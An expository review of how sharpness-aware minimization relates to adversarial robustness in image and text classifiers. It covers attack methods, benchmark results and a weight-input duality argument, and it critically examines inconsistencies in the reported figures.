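# Adversarial robustness from sharpness-aware minimization without adversarial training

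## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. SAM instead lowers the loss the network would have if its weights shifted a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to make networks more accurate on data not used in training, not to make them more secure.

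Researchers later found that networks trained with SAM on unmodified images are also somewhat more resistant to inputs altered to fool them. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 images under very small attacks from 11.4% to 25.4%. Networks given adversarial training stayed above 50% under the same attacks.

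### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. Croce and Hein (2020) define the term formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose a classifier assigns the image x to its correct class. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, the classifier assigns it to another class, and the size of δ is at most ε, the attack budget. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label should stay the same, so an altered picture of a cat should still show a cat.

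The norm used to measure the perturbation δ determines which changes a budget ε allows. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits their combined size, and the attacker can spread the change across many pixel values or concentrate it in a few.

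Pixel values in this literature usually run from 0 to 1. A standard 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences.

Most experiments on SAM and robustness use CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. The usual test budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255, or about 0.5, in ℓ2. Spread evenly, the ℓ2 budget changes each value by about 2.3/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted these budgets for a public leaderboard of defences, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. Zhang and colleagues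 mostly tested SAM at smaller budgets, 1/255 in ℓ∞ and 32/255 in ℓ2, which are an eighth and a quarter of the usual ones. Spread evenly, 32/255 in ℓ2 changes each value by about 0.6/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share that it classifies correctly under *every* change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the strict figure, since a better attack might have caused more errors. In this literature, "robust accuracy" nearly always means such a bound, and it should be reported with the name of the attack and the budget.

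### From one-step attacks to AutoAttack

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w; x, y)\big)$$

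Here w stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The formula is based on a linear argument. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average size of a weight is m, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 1/255, the score changes by about 12m, even though no pixel value moves by more than one step.

Real networks are only roughly linear, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

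$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(w; x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back to its nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses, which suggested to them that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The number of steps matters all the same. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all with a budget of 8/255.

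Gradient masking is a bigger danger than too few attack steps. A network with masked gradients still has adversarial examples, but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. Attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. The paper also lists signs of masking, including a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack without access to the network's gradients beating one that has it.

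Masking can also arise by accident. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has a gradient close to zero wherever a network is almost certain of the right answer, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant therefore makes the gradients vanish without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found this problem in one published CIFAR-10 defence, whose accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks. If SAM changes how confident a network is, it could likewise change the network's accuracy under a simple gradient attack without making it any harder to fool.

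The more varied set was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand for each new defence. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure on a different loss, one that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
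- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Its designers consider it a minimum test, and a stronger attack on a particular defence may still exist.

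### Two min-max problems

Adversarial training (AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimization wrapped around a maximization, and SAM has the same form:

$$\text{AT:}\quad \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(w;\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

$$\text{SAM:}\quad \min_{w}\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(w+v;\ x,\ y)\big]$$

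The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the training examples. In AT the inner maximization is the attacker's problem: find the change δ, within the budget ε, that hurts most. In SAM it ranges over changes v to the weights, within a radius ρ, and the images stay as they are. (Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large weights, left out here.)

The max and the average appear in a different order in the two lines. AT finds a separate δ for each image, while SAM, as Foret and colleagues run it, finds one v for a whole batch, or for the part of a batch that each processor handles. Zhang and colleagues write both problems with the maximum inside the average, which makes the two algorithms look more alike than they are.

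To solve the AT problem, Mądry and colleagues replaced each training image with the output of a short PGD attack (seven steps of size 2/255 for CIFAR-10), then took an ordinary training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this method for smooth functions when the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for their networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

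Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a theorem about generalization. They showed that, for any ρ, the loss on new data is with high probability at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. The bound applies to new data from the same distribution as the training set, so it does not cover an attacker's inputs. The paper's experimental case for SAM also rested on accuracy, not resistance to attack. SAM cut the error of one CIFAR-10 network from 2.2% to 1.6%, and it helped when some training labels were wrong.

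### One step of SAM

Finding the exact point with the highest loss within distance ρ would be too slow, so SAM approximates it with one step of gradient ascent. A full update goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρ·g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this shifted point. Call it g′.
4. Go back to w and take the ordinary downhill step from there: the new weights are w − η·g′, where η is the learning rate.

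Each step of sharpness-aware minimization computes two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as a normal step. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default.

The direction in step 2 comes from a first-order approximation. For a small shift v, the loss at w + v is about L(w) + g·v. The product g·v can be no larger than ‖g‖ times ‖v‖, and it reaches that limit when v points along g. The best shift of length ρ is therefore ρ·g/‖g‖, and it raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖:

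$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(w+v) \;=\; L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla_w L(w)\| + o(\rho)$$

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than ρ. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) derives the same formula for other ways of measuring the weight shift, with the gradient's size measured in the matching "dual" norm. To first order, SAM minimizes the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient, which favors weights around which the loss changes slowly.

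Applying the same expansion to the inputs gives FGSM. For an ℓ∞ budget, the worst small change to an image is ε times the sign of the input gradient, and it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of that gradient's absolute values. To first order, then, AT penalizes the gradient with respect to the inputs, while SAM penalizes the gradient with respect to the weights. The algebra so far does not guarantee that making the weight gradient small also makes the input gradient small.

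A model with two weights can illustrate the SAM step numerically. Suppose its loss is L = ½w₁² + 2w₂², which is four times as curved along w₂ as along w₁. The step starts at w = (3, 1), with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

- The loss is 6.5 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5.
- The uphill shift is 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4), which leads to (3.3, 1.4).
- The gradient there is (3.3, 5.6).
- Applied to the original point, it gives new weights (3 − 0.33, 1 − 0.56) = (2.67, 0.44).

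Plain gradient descent would have gone to (2.7, 0.6). SAM moves 10% further along the gently curved direction and 40% further along the sharply curved one. The first-order formula predicts a loss of 6.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.0 at the shifted point. The actual loss there is 9.365 because the formula ignores curvature.

Step 4 is unusual because it updates the current weights using the gradient computed at the perturbed weights. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this works because that gradient is closer than the local gradient to the direction from the current weights to the worst nearby point. The example supports their explanation. The true maximum within distance 0.5 lies at an angle of about 60.5° from the w₁ axis, while the local gradient points at 53.1° and the gradient from the perturbed weights at 59.5°. In real networks the approximation is often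 much less accurate, and Chen and Zhou found that its accuracy varied widely during training.

Interpreting SAM as minimising "loss plus gradient norm" also has limits. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the penalty disappears and only curvature distinguishes one minimum from another. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) analysed this regime for very small ρ in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*. They proved that SAM with the whole training set in each batch favours minima with low curvature in the most curved direction, while SAM with one example per batch favours minima with low curvature summed over all directions. These are different notions of flatness, and practical batch sizes fall between the two cases.

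Explicitly adding the gradient norm to the loss does not reliably reproduce SAM's benefits in practice. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) trained image classifiers with this penalty. Test accuracy rose with the penalty's strength, up to a strength of 0.1, in networks that used the smooth activation function GELU, but fell in otherwise similar networks that used ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

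## How much robustness SAM adds over standard training

Most of the measurements come from one group of researchers. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported the effect in a workshop paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*. All three later co-wrote the longer conference paper by Zhang and colleagues.

Both papers use the same training recipe. They mainly train PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after epoch 75 and again after epoch 90. For standard training, both papers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on each batch by a step that follows the loss gradient downward. Zhang and colleagues also include Adam, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each weight. Each image classification figure is the average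 of three runs, which varied by less than half a percentage point according to both papers.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The most demanding test in either paper is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
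| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 20.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.7 | 22.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |

At ρ = 0.4, SAM increases robust accuracy over SGD by 20.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Better clean accuracy explains almost none of this gain. Of the CIFAR-10 images that each network classifies correctly before the attack, 34% are still classified correctly under attack with SGD and 55% with SAM. On CIFAR-100, the shares are 15% and 32%.

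SAM achieves more than half of the gain at ρ = 0.1. The gain grows more slowly at larger values, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy dips slightly between 0.2 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also tried ρ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under AutoAttack reached 30.1%.

Clean accuracy, unlike robustness, peaks at ρ = 0.2 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the improvement over SGD is gone by ρ = 0.4, and at 0.5 clean accuracy is 94.5%, the same as with SGD. On CIFAR-100, it is still 1.3 points above SGD at ρ = 0.5. The best ρ for clean accuracy is therefore smaller than the best ρ for robustness. Foret and colleagues recommend a default of 0.05, which is half the smallest value either paper tried on these datasets, so the benefit of SAM at its usual setting is unknown.

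SAM also improves accuracy under attacks other than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, SAM at ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy from SGD's 37.9% to 56.4% under ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and from 35.2% to 54.9% under StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of altering pixel values directly. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels and does not use the network's gradients, accuracy was 10.0% with SGD and 14.3% with SAM. The gain under FGSM was small, from 63.4% to 69.6%, and at ρ = 0.1 there was none. FGSM's single gradient step misses many of the adversarial examples that PGD finds in the SGD network, so much of the difference between SGD and SAM does not show up under FGSM.

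Wei and colleagues varied the budget as well as ρ, again with ten steps of PGD. The table compares standard training with SAM at ρ = 0.4:

| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 28.3 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| ℓ2, 16/255 | 76.1 | 84.0 | 44.5 | 57.0 |
| ℓ2, 32/255 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 21.2 | 36.2 |

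On CIFAR-10, SAM's gain over standard training falls from 16.5 points to 6.7 when the ℓ∞ budget doubles from 1/255 to 2/255. At the larger budget, the SAM network misclassifies more than four in five attacked images.

### Adam or SGD as the baseline

In the introduction to their paper, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which SAM raises CIFAR-100 accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4%. The 3.4% is for a network trained with Adam. Training with SGD gives 11.4%, so SAM's accuracy is about seven times that of Adam and a little more than twice that of SGD.

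SGD is a fairer baseline than Adam, because SAM modifies the SGD step. Comparing SAM with Adam mixes the effect of the weight perturbation with the effect of changing the optimizer. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a model trained with Adam classifies 13.9% of images correctly, and one trained with SGD classifies 31.7% correctly. This 17.8-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from SGD to SAM at ρ = 0.4. Why SGD outperforms Adam is a separate question that bears on whether flatness causes the robustness.

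SAM also uses about twice as much computation as SGD over the same 100 epochs, an advantage that neither paper controls for. Training SGD for twice as many epochs would show whether longer training accounts for any of the gain.

### Conflicting figures

Zhang and colleagues report two different AutoAttack accuracies for SAM at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% in their main table and 57.8% in a later table comparing SAM variants. The lower figure is almost certainly right. It fits the main table's average of 47.5% over all seven attacks, whereas the higher figure would make the average 49.0%. With the same ℓ2 budget, accuracy was 53.5% under PGD and 53.8% under FAB. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of both, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher.

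The table with the error is also the only source for SAM at ρ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. It lists 58.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be 6.6 points higher than at ρ = 0.4, although accuracy under StAdv rose by only 0.9 points. There are no PGD results at this setting to check it against, so the 51.8% at ρ = 0.4 is a safer figure for the best result.

A second conflict is between the two papers' ℓ2 results for standard training on CIFAR-10. With the same network, number of PGD steps and ℓ2 budget, Wei and colleagues report 51.7% robust accuracy and Zhang and colleagues report 41.5%. The two networks have almost identical clean accuracies, and their accuracies under ℓ∞ PGD differ by less than two points, which suggests that the gap comes from the settings of the ℓ2 attack rather than the training. The most likely cause is the step size. If the steps are too short, ten of them may not reach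 the edge of the permitted region, and if they are too long, the attack keeps overshooting.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they repeated the test for *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, a paper proposing a variant of SAM. They note that neither earlier paper states the step size, so they took it from the evaluation script that the earlier researchers had published. Their SAM networks, at ρ = 0.4, then came within a fraction of a point of the 2023 figures in ℓ2. All the results below are for an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 and, where SAM is used, ρ = 0.4:

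| Attack and source | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Wei and colleagues | 51.7 | 64.4 | 21.2 | 36.2 |
| PGD, Wang and colleagues | not tested | 64.3 | not tested | 36.3 |
| PGD, Zhang and colleagues | 41.5 | 58.6 | 17.0 | 31.8 |
| AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues | 31.7 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 25.4 |

Each measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so the lowest figures are the best estimates. As the attacks get stronger, the gain from SAM grows from 12.7 to 17.1 to 20.1 points on CIFAR-10 and stays between 14 and 15 points on CIFAR-100. If the gain came only from gradient masking, it should have shrunk under AutoAttack.

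### Measurements by other researchers

Wang and colleagues also trained SAM networks and reached the same level of robustness as the original group. They did not attack any network trained with plain SGD, so their results don't confirm how much robustness SAM adds. They also used the original group's attack script, so a flaw in it would affect both sets of results.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check, and it shares no authors with the earlier papers. It compares SGD with SAM at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, using 100-step PGD attacks on ResNet50, a deeper network than PreActResNet-18. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, accuracy under attack was 66.5% with SGD and 79.1% with SAM. This gain of 12.6 points is close to the 13.3 points that Zhang and colleagues found on the smaller network at the same ρ and budget. The gain falls to 3.8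 points at 3/255 and disappears at 5/255.

The accuracies are much higher than in the earlier papers, despite the additional steps. One reason is probably that Crawford and colleagues used a targeted attack, which pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class, which is usually easier. The agreement on the gain is therefore encouraging, but the comparison is loose and covers only PGD attacks.

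### Larger datasets and other networks

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues measured 2.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with SGD, 10.3% with SAM at ρ = 0.4, and 10.4% with SAM at ρ = 0.5. Clean accuracy was similar in all three cases, at 57.4%, 57.9% and 57.7% respectively. SAM roughly quadruples robust accuracy here, but AutoAttack still makes the network misclassify most of the images it would otherwise get right.

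The gains are smaller on two other kinds of network. WRN-28-10 is a much wider convolutional network, and DeiT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows:

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 | SAM | 95.4 | 43.6 | 39.3 |
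| WRN-28-10 | SGD | 95.2 | 39.6 | 38.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | SAM | 95.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| DeiT | SGD | 69.2 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| DeiT | SAM | 69.4 | 24.2 | 19.6 |

SAM raises the small network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points, but the wide network's by only 2.4 and the transformer's by 2.9. The wide network is more robust than the small one when both are trained with SGD, but slightly less robust when both are trained with SAM.

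Zhang and colleagues do not say which ρ they used for this comparison. The SAM figures for PreActResNet-18 match their earlier results at ρ = 0.1, not at 0.4, so the table may understate how much robustness SAM can add to all three networks. The caption gives a budget of 1/255, but the AutoAttack figures for the small network match those reported elsewhere for an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. DeiT's clean accuracy of 69% is also very low for CIFAR-10, so its result is a poor guide to well-trained transformers. The ResNet50 result suggests that a larger network can still gain a good deal at a larger ρ, but nobody has published the sweep over ρ on WRN-28-10 that would settle this in the two papers' own setting.

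### Image segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to that class by the number that the network, the true labelling or both assign to it, then averages these ratios over the classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAM on two segmentation datasets. For the Stanford background dataset they trained DeepLabv3, a standard segmentation model, with a ResNet-50 inside it that started from random weights. For VOC2012 they used a smaller network, MobileNetV2, which had already learned from ImageNet. The attack was ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 1/255 in ℓ∞ or 1 in ℓ2. The table gives mIoU in per cent, and the budgets beside AT are those used in training:

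| Training | Stanford, clean | Stanford, ℓ∞ | Stanford, ℓ2 | VOC, clean | VOC, ℓ∞ | VOC, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 64.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 37.7 | 47.1 |
| Adam | 62.2 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 65.2 | 28.9 | 36.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 38.9 | 48.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.02 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 50.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.03 | 64.5 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 68.3 | 38.8 | 49.9 |
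| SAM, ρ = 0.04 | 64.6 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 67.5 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 64.6 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 68.6 | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 55.1 | – | – | – |
| AT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 | – | – | – |
| AT, ℓ2 64/255 | – | – | – | 60.3 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| AT, ℓ2 128/255 | – | – | – | 56.5 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
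| AT, ℓ2 255/255 | – | – | – | 53.7 | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Every SAM setting beats SGD under attack, but by at most 1.4 points on Stanford and 3.5 on VOC. Much of this gain comes from better segmentation of clean images. On VOC, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the SGD network's score by 29.2 points and that of the SAM network at ρ = 0.05 by 28.2, a difference of one point. The gain also does not rise steadily with ρ. The values of ρ are about a tenth of those in the classification experiments, which may be why the effect is so small.

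On Stanford, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 slightly beats SAM under attack but scores about five points lower on clean images. With larger training budgets, it does worse than the best SAM setting both on clean images and under ℓ∞ attack. The Stanford attack lowers these networks' scores only a little, so their ranking under attack largely reflects their clean performance. VOC is the more informative test. There, the best adversarially trained network scores 16.5 points higher than the best SAM network under ℓ∞ attack but 8.3 points lower on clean images.

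### Text classification

Attacks on text replace words with others of similar meaning, since text has no pixel values to change slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. They trained for three epochs, comparing SAM at ρ = 0.05 with a baseline that used the AdamW optimizer. They then attacked the models with two methods that search for damaging word substitutions, the improved genetic algorithm (IGA) and particle swarm optimization (PSO).

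"Adversarial training" means something simpler in this experiment than in the min-max problem. The researchers ran an attack, added the adversarial reviews it found to the training set, and trained on the enlarged set. They did this with IGA, with PSO and with a third attack called TextFooler. The attack columns show the success rate in per cent, so lower is better:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success | IGA success |
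|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| AT with IGA | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |
| AT with PSO | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| AT with TextFooler | 83.6 | 21.1 | 72.9 |

SAM lowers the success rate of both attacks without reducing clean accuracy. If the success rate counts only reviews the model classified correctly before the attack, as is usual, accuracy rises from about 13% to 22% under IGA and from about 65% to 70% under PSO.

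Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not help much here, because attack success rates averaged over its three versions are 2.9 points higher than SAM's under PSO and 2.6 points higher under IGA. But individual versions can beat SAM. Training on IGA examples protects better against IGA, and training on PSO examples is marginally better against PSO. Training on TextFooler examples also protects better against IGA, even though the model saw no IGA examples in training. SAM's advantage is that it helps against both attacks. The experiment used one small model, one dataset and one value of ρ, so it does not establish how widely this advantage holds.

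### Image corruptions

CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test images, measures robustness to accidental damage such as noise, blur or fog, rather than to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 images for each of nine corruption types, at the middle of five severity levels. Average accuracy was 34.9% with SGD and 32.6% with SAM at ρ = 0.3. SAM also did worse than SGD at the other three values of ρ, averaging between 32.0% and 33.9%. Adversarially trained networks scored 15.7% after ℓ∞ training and 23.1% after ℓ2 training, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that SAM is far more robust than adversarial training to realistic damage.

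These figures do not match other results on the same benchmark. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (Aizawa and Hayashi, 2025) reports that a ResNet18 scored 74.1% with SGD and 75.8% with SAM across all 15 main corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. That is more than twice the score of a similar network in the earlier table, although the two had nearly the same clean accuracy. The earlier table used nine corruptions at medium severity, but this seems unlikely to account for a gap of 39 points.

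The adversarially trained rows are even stranger. The ℓ∞ network classifies 84.5% of clean images correctly, but only 16.1% of brightened images, 16.7% of JPEG-compressed images and 17.3% of images with added shot noise. All nine of its corruption scores lie between 11.6% and 18.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Such different kinds of damage should not all reduce a working classifier to nearly the same accuracy. An error in preparing the images for evaluation could explain this, but the paper gives too little detail to identify one. Aizawa and Hayashi tested no adversarially trained networks, so their results cast doubt on the whole table but cannot replace these rows. Until someone repeats the test, the table cannot be used as evidence that SAM handles corruption better than AT.

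The later comparisons of SAM with SGD are more credible and more consistent. SAM scored higher than SGD on all three networks that Aizawa and Hayashi tested, by 1.0 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.4 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-100-C. SAM also raised clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points in the same experiments, so much of the improvement on corrupted images may come from better overall classification.

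## How a change to the input can be rewritten as a change to the weights

SAM does not alter images during training, so its effect on adversarial robustness needs an explanation. It penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input. The proposed link between the two is weight-input duality. A layer multiplies its weights by its input, so a small change to either can have the same effect on the output.

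### The smallest matching weight change

Take a linear layer z = Wx, where x is the input and W the weight matrix. Changing the input by δ or the weights by Δ gives

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$$

The two outputs are equal whenever Δx = Wδ. Every later layer then receives the same values, so the prediction and the loss are also the same. Zhang and colleagues compare the two expansions informally and argue that if the later layers tolerate small changes around Wx, the network should also tolerate small changes to x. They do not work out which Δ matches a given δ, or how large it has to be.

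Many weight changes satisfy Δx = Wδ. To find the smallest, measure Δ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as SAM does. The length of Δx is at most ‖Δ‖ times ‖x‖, so any matching Δ must have a norm of at least ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. One choice reaches this minimum:

$$\Delta = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\| = \frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|x\|} \le \frac{\|W\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}$$

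Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Every row of this Δ is a multiple of x, so Δ has no component that would leave the output for this input unchanged.

A small example shows the sizes involved. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

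The original output is (7, 10). Changing the input moves it by Wδ = (0.3, 0.4), to (7.3, 10.4). Since ‖x‖² = 25, the smallest weight change with the same effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.036 & 0.048 \\ 0.048 & 0.064 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W + Δ by x also gives (7.3, 10.4). The norm of Δ is 0.5/5 = 0.1, less than half the length of δ, which is about 0.22. Changing only the first column of W could produce the same output, but that change would need a norm of about 0.17.

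If W is the first layer of a network, this argument gives an exact inequality for each example, with no linear approximation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(W;\,x+\delta,\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le \varepsilon\|W\|/\|x\|} L(W+\Delta;\,x,\,y)$$

Every input change on the left has a matching weight change on the right. So if a network's loss on an image stays low under *all* weight changes of this size, the network also resists every ℓ2 attack on that image within budget ε.

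### From weight gradients to input gradients

The same multiplication links the two gradients. Write u for the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the layer's output z. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W \ell = u\,x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x \ell = W^{\top}u$$

The weight gradient has norm ‖u‖·‖x‖, and the input gradient has a length of at most ‖W‖·‖u‖. Eliminating ‖u‖ gives

$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W \ell\|$$

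The inequality sets an upper limit on sensitivity to the input, but the actual sensitivity can be much lower. In the example above, ‖W‖ is about 2.62 and ‖x‖ is 5. If u = (0.6, 0.8), the weight gradient has norm 5, so the input gradient can have norm at most 2.62, and its actual norm is 2.61. If u = (−0.8, 0.6), the weight gradient's norm and the limit are unchanged, but the input gradient's norm is only 0.45.

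To first order, SAM penalizes the length of the gradient over all the weights. The first layer's part of that gradient cannot be longer than the whole, so a short overall gradient also limits the input gradient. To first order, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 32/255 can raise the loss by about 0.13 times the input gradient's length, and an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1/255 on a CIFAR image can raise it by at most 0.22 times that length.

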